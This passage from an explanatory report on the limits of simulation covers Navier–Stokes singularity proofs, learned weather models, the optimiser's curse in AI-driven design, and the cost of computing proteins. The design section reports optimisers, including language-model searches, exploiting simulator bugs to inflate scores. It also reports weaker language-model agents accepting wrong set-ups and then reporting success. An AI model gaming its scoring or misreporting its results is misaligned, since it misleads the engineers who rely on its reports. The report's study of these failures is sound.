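Unlimited computing power would let a simulator solve its equations exactly, but it would not correct equations that are wrong or incomplete. Often they leave out something ordinary, such as sulphur corrosion in a flow program. But two mathematical results from 2026 show that the Navier–Stokes equations can fail to describe a real fluid even when the problem contains only the fluid.

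The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. Mathematicians had long asked whether smooth motion in an incompressible fluid always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, in which the speed at some point grows without limit within a finite time. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out differences in speed, but nobody knew whether it always prevents a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

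OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that a singularity can form. About 10,000 AI agents worked at once to find the proof. The system also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

The theorem itself is in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. For any positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its total kinetic energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and escapes along its axis. Moving inward speeds up the rotation, as when a skater pulls in her arms, while viscosity carries some of the rotation back out. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2), its height shrinks as τ^(1/2−h), and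 its speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, and so to

τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h),

which falls to zero. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and slightly more than ten times faster, but holds only about a ninth or a tenth of the energy.

The hard part was keeping the force smooth. It is easy to choose a flow and calculate the force that would produce it, but for this vortex alone that force would become infinite too. OpenAI's construction surrounds the core with small ring-shaped pulses that draw energy from the surrounding shear. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, then proved that forces leading to a singularity lie arbitrarily close to any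 smooth force by one averaged measure, although the peak strength of the force added to the smooth one grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks.

That left the question of whether a fluid can reach a singularity with nothing pushing it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with the AI model Claude, proved that it can. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes that their fluid's initial motion is smooth and confined to a bounded region. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof comes with roughly 600,000 lines of Lean. The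 Lean code takes the approximate solution as given, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the file containing that solution when Faisal (2026) described the work a day later in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

Years before either proof, Kerr and Oliver wrote that if singularities form, "our description of small scale flow must be missing essential physics." A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so it must depart from the equations at some point. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) estimates the core radius at which this happens for a vortex like OpenAI's. In a liquid, the pressure in the core drops so far that vapour bubbles form when the radius is still about a millimetre. In a gas, changes in density become important at about thirty micrometres. Molecules in air at sea level travel about 0.07 micrometres between collisions, so the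 equations for an incompressible fluid would be wrong long before anyone needed to track individual molecules. In a perfect solution of those equations, the speed would still keep rising. An engineer could switch to equations that include boiling or changes in density, but these also have limits.

The proofs do not imply that ordinary engineering computations fail. They show that certain forces and starting motions lead to a singularity, but not that the flow around a wing does. The gas in a jet engine is compressible, so engine programs usually solve a different version of the equations. A program with a fixed grid also cannot produce a true singularity. *The Neural Forcing for Three-Dimensional Incompressible Navier-Stokes finite time blowup* (2026) explains that one standard approximation, at a fixed resolution and under a bounded force, stays finite over any finite time. A crash in such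 a program is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a singularity. Nor do the proofs make the measurements that engineers use to validate their flow programs any less reliable.

### People and adversaries

No known equations predict what a pedestrian will do. A pedestrian may step out when a car slows down but wait if it hesitates, so the simulator has to model human judgement as well as the car. Developers can fit a model to recorded behaviour, but the automated car being tested may change that behaviour. If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, some will cut in front of them more often than in any earlier recording.

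An adversary is even harder to simulate, because he can study the system before choosing what to do. Suppose a radio receiver copes with 99.9% of the jamming signals in a simulated test. That percentage depends on how the tester chose the signals, and a jammer who discovers one of the remaining 0.1% can use it every time.

### Statistics instead of one exact path

The main reply is that tests rarely need to predict a system's exact path. An engine designer wants to know the average heat reaching a blade, not the position of each eddy at a given moment, and a regulator wants to know how often a car crashes. Such statistics can be very stable even when the system is chaotic.

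For example, a number x between 0 and 1 can be repeatedly replaced with 4x(1−x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to ten digits can't usefully predict x after about 33 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, x spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. A computer that gets every individual value wrong after step 33 still calculates this fraction very closely.

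Direct simulations of turbulence are useful because they can closely match the average energy loss in a real turbine, even though no simulated eddy matches a real one. Weather services also rely on statistics when they run a forecast many times from slightly different starting states and report a 70% chance of rain. Relying on statistics works for a test if the runs cover the possible states in the right proportions, conditions hold steady long enough to average over, and the simulator's errors don't bias the average. It doesn't help an investigator who wants to reconstruct a particular crash, or a town that has to decide whether to evacuate before a particular hurricane.

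Estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes around 100/p runs, which is a billion runs if p is one in ten million. Unlimited computing power would make those runs possible, but it would not correct errors in the inputs, which can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a braking test fails whenever the tyres' grip μ falls below 0.55, and that grip varies from road to road in a bell curve with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. That limit is five standard deviations below the average, so the test fails about 3 times in ten million. If the standard deviation is really 0.055, the test fails about 27 times in ten million. A 10% error in one input therefore makes the estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of nearly ten, though it hardly changes the average stopping distance.

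Measuring the grip of a few hundred roads would give the standard deviation to within several per cent. It would not show whether grip still follows the bell curve five standard deviations from the average, where none of those roads is likely to lie. The curve also doesn't describe grip on an oil spill or a patch of black ice. Extra computing makes the estimate of a rare event's probability more precise but not more correct, because that probability comes from assumptions about conditions the tester has hardly ever observed.

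### Do learned simulators escape the limit?

A learned simulator doesn't need anyone to write down its equations, and it may pick up effects that a conventional simulator leaves out. It also usually runs much faster once trained. Weather forecasting is the best place to check whether learned simulators avoid some of these problems, because meteorologists have decades of global records to train on and find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right.

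AI weather forecasts are now very good. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), reports that in the 2026 Atlantic hurricane season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well. One part of one season contains few storms, but *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, by the news agency AFP (2026), reports a similar advantage more generally, with the model's three-day forecasts on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors doubled daily, gaining a day would be equivalent to halving the initial error. This large practical gain is compatible with a limit on prediction, because the older forecasts could have been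 well short of that limit.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* tests whether AI weather models reproduce the growth of errors by comparing them with two physics-based programs, the weather model ICON and a simpler climate model, PlaSim. Researchers change the starting state and measure how far the forecasts drift apart. In both physics-based programs, the tiniest changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. None of the AI models shows this growth, though they behave much like the physics-based programs after large changes. The AI models can also run the weather backwards with some skill, which is unexpected for a chaotic system.

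*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds much the same in four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread from small scales to larger ones, but they grow too slowly at first.

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change, so the evidence that small errors grow rapidly in it comes largely from theory and from other simulators. The atmosphere could therefore be more predictable than physicists believed, and the AI models could have picked up on this. But AI models of the simulator PlaSim also miss the rapid growth, and researchers can rerun PlaSim with small changes and see that errors in it do grow quickly. In that case, at least, the AI model is wrong about the system it imitates. A likely reason that AI models of the real atmosphere miss the growth is that their standard training record has a grid spacing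 of about 30 kilometres, which is too coarse to capture the small eddies where errors grow fastest.

This flaw does little harm to everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are not tiny. But it could mislead a tester who judges how reliable a prediction is by making small changes and comparing the runs. The runs would stay close together, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the outcome was certain.

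Outside weather forecasting, claims that learned simulators beat conventional ones have often rested on weak comparisons. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on machine learning for the equations of fluids and related systems in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared the AI with a weak version of the competition. For example, a learned simulator can look a thousand times faster than a conventional program that is computing the answer far more accurately than necessary. A fair comparison would set the conventional program to the same accuracy as the learned simulator. The review, which is now two years old, also found signs that researchers seldom publish the cases where machine learning performs worse.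 The hurricane results do not have the same weakness, because they were compared with official forecasts, which are about the strongest competition available. But those results are evidence only about weather, so a learned simulator of turbine blades would need its own comparison.

AI weather models can also fail on events more extreme than those in their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data and tested it on category 5 storms. The model could not forecast them properly, so it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones behave. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model forecast strong storms in that basin with some skill, apparently because its training data still included similar storms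 from other basins.

A learned simulator therefore replaces much of the computing with data, and it is unreliable where the data have gaps. Measurements contain few of the rare failures that safety tests are meant to find. For a new engine, the data may have to come from a conventional simulator, and the learned simulator then learns that simulator's mistakes along with its physics. An AI-designed blade with an unfamiliar shape may have no close match in either kind of data.

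## What goes wrong when an AI optimises a design against an imperfect simulator?

When an engineer draws a turbine blade from experience and then simulates it, the simulator is about as likely to underrate the blade as to overrate it. But when a program tries a million blades in the simulator and keeps the one with the best score, that blade probably won partly because the simulator overrated it, since the score doesn't distinguish a good blade from an overrated one. Decision theorists call this the *optimiser's curse*. A simulator accurate enough to check a human's design can therefore still be badly wrong about a design that a search has picked.

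### How much of the best score is real

Suppose each design's score is its real quality plus an error. Across the candidates, quality and error vary independently in bell curves with an average of zero and a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the best design a score of about 4.86 × √2 = 6.9. Its expected quality is

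score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which here is half the score, or 3.4. The other 3.4 is error. With a perfect simulator, the same search would have found a design of quality 4.9.

A safety margin that works for a single design can fail for the design that scores best in a search. Suppose an engineer allows for a simulator error of two standard deviations. The error exceeds that allowance about 2% of the time for a design chosen without the simulator's help, but about 97% of the time for the design the simulator ranks best out of a million.

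The split between quality and error depends on how large the errors are:

| Variance of the error | Best score in a million | Real quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

So a less accurate simulator produces higher scores but worse designs. Searching for longer still improves the design in this model. When the error variance is 1, the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates has a score of 4.6 and a real quality of 2.3. Extending the search to a million candidates adds about 1.1 to the quality and twice as much to the score.

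### When a few errors are enormous

Longer searches can stop helping if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the largest error among a million designs is typically around a thousand, while quality still rarely exceeds 4 or 5. The search then picks the design with the largest error, whose quality is on average about the same as that of a design picked at random.

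*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If quality and error are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of designs scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

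The paper studies reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and the ones it measured looked light-tailed. A physics simulator may well be worse. An ordinary modelling error might change a blade's predicted losses by a few per cent, but a bug that creates energy from nothing can add almost any amount to a design's score.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that independence seems not to hold in practice. In engineering, a search for better designs tends to move towards unusual ones, for which simulators are often least accurate. *ShapeBench* (2026), a set of test problems for optimising aerodynamic shapes, gives an example with NeuralFoil, a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of a wing's cross-section. In ordinary flow, its average drag error relative to XFOIL, a slower physics-based program, can be as low as 0.37%. The lift-to-drag ratio was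 off by about 9% for the design with the best ratio, and by up to 18% for some other designs the searches tried. Part of the increase comes from taking a ratio, which can compound errors in lift and drag. When the designs had to work at several operating points, the error for the best ones was at most 2.67%.

### Faults that a search can find

Optimisers have exploited simulator faults for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best designs with random changes. They chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

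In one account, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, and some gained energy from nothing by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator used the same simple stepping method as the falling ball at the start of this report. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, that method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔ)² at every step, where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δ is the time step. A thousand steps add 0.1% to the energy if ωΔ is 0.001, but multiply it by about 21,000 if ωΔ is 0.1. A researcher who checked the simulator only on slow swimming would therefore have found nothing wrong.

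In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. The controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator treated the landing as gentle. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. His physicist collaborators corrected their model, but the search then found another violation of physics, and the physicists gave up on the project.

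An optimiser can produce an absurd design even with an accurate simulator if it hasn't been given every requirement. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as earlier solutions but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The optics may have been correct, but nobody had told the program that the lens had to be a practical size. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) reports that some methods for reducing a car's drag smoothed the car into a featureless shape. Such a shape does have less drag, so a better flow simulator would not have prevented this.

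Language models can now find designs that exploit either physics missing from a simulator or errors in its calculations. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program that arranges solar panels above a flat roof. A simulator traced the sunlight through one June day in Boston and computed the energy collected. The first search reached about four times the yield of a flat panel by leaving panels hovering in mid-air, which was possible because the simulator did not model gravity. The researchers then added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked so closely that the simulator missed collisions between light rays and panels and counted the same light several times.

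The hovering design was the 104th in its search. A language model can evidently reach a serious exploit in about a hundred attempts, far fewer than the million in the worked example, because it doesn't choose its candidates at random. An earlier human design was an open cube. After the patches, the best design with the same panel area collected 2.9% more energy than the cube in simulation. The gain is believable, but it covers a single day and counts only direct sunlight.

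Language models have become more capable optimisers, which makes errors in simulators matter more. *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) found that leading models showed considerable knowledge of rocket design but struggled to improve a rocket using feedback from a flight simulator, although models trained by reinforcement learning in that simulator did better. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a tube that holds an artery open. Within fifteen simulations, it reduced the strain measure it was optimising by a third, whereas a conventional optimiser that started from the original design reduced it by only a tenth. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker language models accepted incorrect set-ups and then reported success. A simulator that works properly can still model the wrong problem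 if it is set up incorrectly.

### Rockets that people built and fired

In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) gave a language model control of a flight simulator, a design program and software for 3D printing. They used this system to build four hobby rockets, designing some of the parts themselves, and launched them in May 2026. All four flew stably. Two carried altimeters, which recorded peak heights of 276 and 479 metres, or 81% and 84% of the simulated heights.

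Since both rockets fell short by a similar amount, the simulator may simply overestimate height in general. Two flights are too few to distinguish such a bias from the optimiser's curse, and the team spent much of its effort on stability rather than height. The team can easily correct a steady bias by subtracting it from its next prediction.

The two failures had little to do with the height prediction. One rocket's parachute charge fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of 10. By then the rocket was already falling, and the jolt from the parachute tore the body apart. In the other failure, the parachute compartment never opened, and the rocket buried itself about four metres deep in the soil. Pak and colleagues trace the first failure to the delay charge, which somebody has to drill to the right depth by hand. A flight simulator that assumes the charge fires on time can't predict that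 failure.

The best-known engines of this kind come from LEAP 71, a company in Dubai whose program Noyron turns a specification, such as fuel type and thrust, into a complete engine design for 3D printing. A journalist from TCT Magazine watched the first firing, in England in June 2024, and described it in *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*. Before ignition, the engineers tried to push 0.67 kilograms per second through the engine, but only 0.583 got through because the pressure drop was much higher than Noyron had predicted. A second attempt reached 0.654, possibly because the first had flushed out some debris. The engineers had washed cutting fluid and metal chips out of the engine that morning, and its cooling channels are only 0.8 millimetres wide at the narrowest. They suspected that rough surfaces in the printed channels caused the rest of the excess pressure drop. The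 engine then burned for 3.5 seconds and, later, for 12 seconds, without damage. AEL, which operates the test site, confirms in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* that the engine ran at its design thrust of 5 kilonewtons.

The June engine stayed cooler than expected, so LEAP 71 updated Noyron's heat calculations. In December 2024 the company fired an *aerospike*, an engine with a central spike instead of the usual bell-shaped nozzle. According to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*, the engine worked at the first attempt but ran hotter than intended, and the company decided not to risk another run. Measurements from one type of engine had not been enough to predict the temperature of the next type correctly.

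LEAP 71 later tested two methane engines with four times the thrust. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the one with a bell nozzle reached steady operation, while the aerospike managed only one burn because of startup trouble. LEAP 71 puts the bell engine's combustion efficiency at more than 93%. The company also says, in *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines*, that all temperatures and pressures fell within expected ranges, but it doesn't give the ranges. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that a manufacturer in Shanghai had printed a LEAP 71 aerospike ten times as powerful as these engines, with firing tests planned for later in the year.

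Outside observers have confirmed that a computer-generated engine can light and run for several seconds, but the evidence that Noyron predicts performance accurately comes mostly from LEAP 71. The engines are also fairly weak evidence about the optimiser's curse. The company's founders describe Noyron as engineering knowledge they translated into rules by hand, and a program that follows rules has less opportunity to exploit a simulator's errors than one that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best.

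### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to score each design by Monte Carlo simulation, with random values for things like friction, temperature and material strength. This penalises designs that depend on one particular value. When given more panels, Brenner and colleagues' search produced such a design, a waffle-shaped structure with some walls tilted by exactly 19 degrees, the sun's angle from the vertical at noon on the simulated day. Scoring the panels over a whole year would remove the reward for matching that one noon. But random sun angles would not have stopped the panels from hovering, because gravity was missing from every run.

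Using several independent simulators can catch faults that random inputs miss. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a serious bug that inflates its score in a given simulator. Among a million candidates, about 100 will do so, and the optimiser will probably choose one of them. If a design must also pass in a second simulator with an unrelated bug that is just as rare, the expected number that exploit both bugs is 0.01. However, a good design will be rejected if either simulator scores it too low.

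For ordinary errors, the benefit of averaging several simulators depends on how correlated their errors are. If each simulator has an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average score from k simulators has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With unrelated errors, using four simulators instead of one raises the real quality of the top-scoring design in a million from 3.4 to 4.3. With a correlation of 0.5, four simulators raise it to only 3.8, and no number of them can get it above 4.0. Simulators often share errors. NeuralFoil was trained on XFOIL's results, so agreement between the two is not evidence that XFOIL is right. Programs that use the same turbulence model have a similar problem.

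Engineers can also penalise designs unlike those the simulator is known to handle. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised a small glider's wing together with its flight controls, using NeuralFoil, which gives a confidence score with each prediction. With no limit on confidence, the search for a short landing produced a very thick wing section whose upper surface crossed its lower one, and NeuralFoil's confidence fell almost to zero. XFOIL could not find a solution at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and at the rest NeuralFoil's median error was 13%. When the researchers required a confidence of at least 0.6 wherever the glider flew, the median error fell to 3.5%. The resulting wing was physically possible, although its predicted value on the landing measure being minimised was 20% higher than the impossible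 wing's.

The method also blocks good designs that are unfamiliar, though finding them is often the reason for using an AI. How the penalty works also matters. Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising average departure from familiar behaviour can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, since a system can behave normally nearly all the time and occasionally exploit an enormous error. Affinita and colleagues avoid that problem with a rule that every design has to meet.

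Physical tests can reveal errors that all the simulators share. In the worked example with an error variance of 1, suppose the engineers build the ten highest-scoring designs, measure them accurately and keep the best. Its quality is about 4.3 on average, compared with 3.4 for the design that the simulator ranks first. Ten tests recover more than half of the quality lost to the simulator's errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, all ten designs may be worthless, but then the engineers at least know that the simulator has a fault.

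The measurements can also improve the simulator before the next search. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training a learned simulator to withstand an optimiser that looks for its errors, and using those errors to decide which real data to collect. LEAP 71 takes a similar but less formal approach. It says it has fired an engine about once a month, deliberately varying the designs and feeding the results back into Noyron. This works well for faults that appear within seconds, but a 12-second firing gives little information about a crack that takes hundreds of firings to grow.

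### Could mechanical design become cheap to check?

Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, has made discoveries in areas like matrix multiplication, where a computer can check answers quickly. Some people hope that good enough physics simulators would allow similar discoveries in mechanical engineering, with an AI searching through millions of machines and finding some far better than any human design. A more careful version of this view allows for small errors in the simulator. It holds that engineers could adjust a machine that almost works, which is much easier than inventing it, and that random variation during the search would favour machines that tolerate such errors.

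People with manufacturing experience reply that a working prototype is usually the easy part. For example, a robot might load metal parts into a cutting machine while a coolant hose washes away the chips. If somebody bumps the hose, chips may slowly pile up where the robot puts the next part, and after a few hours the robot can't place it properly. To predict this, a simulator would have to model the chips' shape, the coolant flow, the wear on the cutting tool, and the person who bumps the hose. Building such a model could easily take longer than running the machine for a day. Optimists answer that developers would have to model each kind of machine only once, and that even an expensive simulation may cost less than a factory.

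The two sides partly disagree about which errors matter. A simulator doesn't have to be exact, since an error variance of 0.01 in the table above barely worsens the search's results. But the errors have to stay that small for the strange designs that a search reaches, and even rare errors must not be enormous. That seems achievable for a narrow problem with plenty of measurements, such as the drag of a wing section in smooth flow. It is much harder for a whole machine that has to run for years, because the measurements needed to check the simulator also take years.

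## Can a computer tell whether an AI-designed protein will work?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does depends on which other molecules it sticks to. AI systems can now design a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. To establish in advance that a binder will work, a computer would have to predict that the chain folds as intended, that it stays attached to its target in warm salty water, and that attaching to it helps the patient. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation for the chemistry in 1926, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows so steeply with the size of the molecule that nobody can do so for a protein.

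### The exact calculation

Chemists describe the electrons in a molecule by *orbitals*, each of which can hold two electrons of opposite spin. A *configuration* is one way of placing the electrons in the orbitals. The true state of the molecule is a weighted mixture of configurations, so an exact program has to find a weight for every one. For 30 electrons in 30 orbitals, with 15 electrons of each spin, the number of configurations is

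(30 choose 15)² = 155,117,520² ≈ 2.4×10¹⁶.

At eight bytes each, the weights would fill about 190 petabytes. Adding one electron and one orbital multiplies the number of configurations by almost four, so 40 electrons in 40 orbitals have nearly 800,000 times as many.

The largest exact calculation so far describes a single magnesium atom. In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) distributed its 12 electrons over 100 places, which gives 1.05×10¹⁵ configurations. The run took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. It fitted into memory only because the team compressed the weights from 112 petabytes to under half a petabyte. A dissertation on the method, *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2026), still calls it the largest. The previous record, according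 to *Go Green* (2024), was 1.3×10¹² configurations, for propane. Even these results are exact only for the chosen set of orbitals, and a larger set would give a slightly different energy.

A binder of 100 amino acids has about 6,000 electrons, and the number of its configurations has thousands of digits. Conventional computers will not become fast enough to work through that many.

Finding the exact answer takes exponential computing time, but chemists can often get close to it in much less. Nitrogenase, the enzyme that lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, contains a cluster of metal atoms that researchers have long proposed as an early task for quantum computers. The standard model of the cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, or over 10³⁵ configurations. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*,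 estimated its lowest energy on ordinary computers to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of *chemical accuracy*. The cluster has a great many competing states, but each is fairly simple, so they could rank the candidates with fast methods and spend their computing time on the best few. An earlier calculation had an estimated error of 63 kilocalories per mole. The new figure is an extrapolation, and the best guaranteed upper limit is 8.8 kilocalories per mole higher. The model also holds the atoms still and treats the surrounding protein crudely.

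### What would a quantum computer change?

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, so it can represent a mixture of configurations directly. Two qubits per orbital are enough, so 60 qubits could hold the state that takes 2.4×10¹⁶ numbers to store on an ordinary computer.

Real qubits make errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) estimate that the nitrogenase model would take 1.4 days to run on a machine with 6 to 16 million physical qubits. At $7,000 an hour, which they consider optimistic, the calculation would cost about $230,000. They compared seven molecules at this price and found ordinary computers cheaper for six. For nitrogenase, which is cheaper depends on the choice of ordinary method and how its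 cost is extrapolated. A realistic model of the cluster would be even larger, and *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) suggests that a quantum advantage there may be further away than people expected.

Researchers have already used small quantum processors to simulate proteins. In *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing*, Merz, Shajan and colleagues (2026) studied the enzyme trypsin with benzamidine, a small molecule known to block it, and the surrounding water, 12,635 atoms in all. They cut the system into thousands of fragments and solved these with one 156-qubit processor and two supercomputers. The energy of the largest fragment was within 0.1 kilocalories per mole of a trusted reference. But the *binding energy*, which is negative if two molecules attract each other, came out at +36 kilocalories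 per mole, which would mean that benzamidine does not bind. After a correction for long-range electric forces, it was −131. An ordinary method applied to the same fragments gave +28 and −131, so the quantum processor did not cause the error. The calculation used the crudest set of orbitals in common use, and solving each fragment accurately could not make up for that. For a second protein, using a better set of orbitals around the binding site changed the binding energy from +9 to −21.

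Even a perfect quantum computer would also have to calculate energies for many different arrangements of the same protein. Proteins constantly bend and jostle against water, so their binding strength depends on an average over a vast number of arrangements, each with its own energy. In *How to use quantum computers for biomolecular free energies*, Günther, Weymuth and colleagues (2025) estimate how long this would take for a cancer drug containing the metal ruthenium. They would calculate about 4,000 accurate energies for a small region and train a neural network on them to supply the rest. At 20 minutes per energy, one quantum computer would need two months. They think the whole procedure should take 24 hours to compete with laboratory experiments, and that would require dozens of quantum computers working in parallel. They expect a fully quantum treatment of the protein and drug to remain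 out of reach for decades.

### Following the atoms

*Molecular dynamics* leaves out the electrons and treats each atom as a ball that obeys Newton's laws. The forces come from an approximate energy formula, or *force field*, whose main terms are

E = Σ k(r − r₀)² + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶) + Σ C·q₁q₂/r.

The first sum models each chemical bond as a spring with a resting length r₀. The second makes atoms repel each other at very short distances and attract weakly a little farther out, and the third covers the attraction and repulsion between electric charges q. Researchers fit the constants to experiments and quantum calculations. Bonds cannot break in the usual force fields, so these simulations can't show an enzyme carrying out its reaction.

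The simulation's time step has to be about 2 femtoseconds (2×10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because the fastest vibrations in a protein last only about 10 femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes 5×10¹¹ steps, which have to be computed one after another. A single graphics processor can simulate roughly a microsecond a day for a small protein in water, so it would need nearly three years to reach a millisecond. Purpose-built supercomputers reached a millisecond more than a decade ago.

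Good binders stay bound for much longer than that. Biochemists measure the strength of binding by the *dissociation constant* K_D, the concentration of free binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. A lower K_D means tighter binding. K_D equals the rate at which the pair separates divided by the rate at which it forms. If K_D is 1 nanomolar and the pair forms at a typical rate of 10⁶ per molar per second, it separates about once in 1,000 seconds. Simulating that long would take 5×10¹⁷ steps, or nearly three million years on that graphics processor.

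Chemists avoid the wait by turning the attraction off gradually. Günther and colleagues describe how the program multiplies the interaction between the two molecules by a number λ, lowers λ from 1 to 0 in small steps, and adds up the changes in *free energy*, which includes the effect of the molecules' jostling. The intermediate stages are physically impossible, but the total depends only on the first and last states. A second calculation accounts for the loose molecule's contact with water.

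The calculated free energy has to be very precise. It is related to binding strength by ΔG = RT·ln K_D, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature, so at room temperature an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the predicted K_D tenfold. Even an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes it about fivefold. For an ordinary organic molecule and its protein, Günther and colleagues report a force-field value within 0.1 kilocalories per mole of the measured one. For the ruthenium drug, the force field gave −4.6 and their best quantum method −2.7, a 23-fold difference in K_D. No measurement was available to show which is closer. Designed binders consist of ordinary amino acids, which is the easier case, but they are much larger and more flexible than a drug molecule, so the averaging is harder.

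### Simulating a cell

A protein that binds its target in a test tube may not have the intended effect in a living thing. The most complete cell simulations describe JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists reduced to fewer than 500 genes. In 2022, a group led from the University of Illinois published a model that followed the whole cell in three dimensions for 20 minutes. Its successor, which first appeared in 2025, covers the full life cycle of about 100 minutes, during which the cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. The newer model reproduces measured quantities such as the doubling time.

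Both models treat proteins as particles that react at rates researchers measured or estimated beforehand, and neither model contains atoms. To add a newly designed protein, researchers would have to supply the rates at which it binds to everything else in the cell, which are what the test is meant to measure. Another team has assembled a near-atomic model of the same bacterium, with about 560 million particles representing some six billion atoms. Simulating one minute of the cell's life with it would take around 3×10¹⁵ steps, and a typical human cell has tens of thousands of times the bacterium's volume.

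### Predicting the shape instead

Protein designers skip nearly all of this by using *structure predictors*, neural networks that predict a protein's folded shape directly from its sequence. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, and open alternatives such as Boltz also predict how a protein fits together with other kinds of molecules. These networks were trained on the roughly 200,000 structures that laboratories have measured over half a century. They are learned simulators that leave out time, since they output the final shape without calculating how the protein got there.

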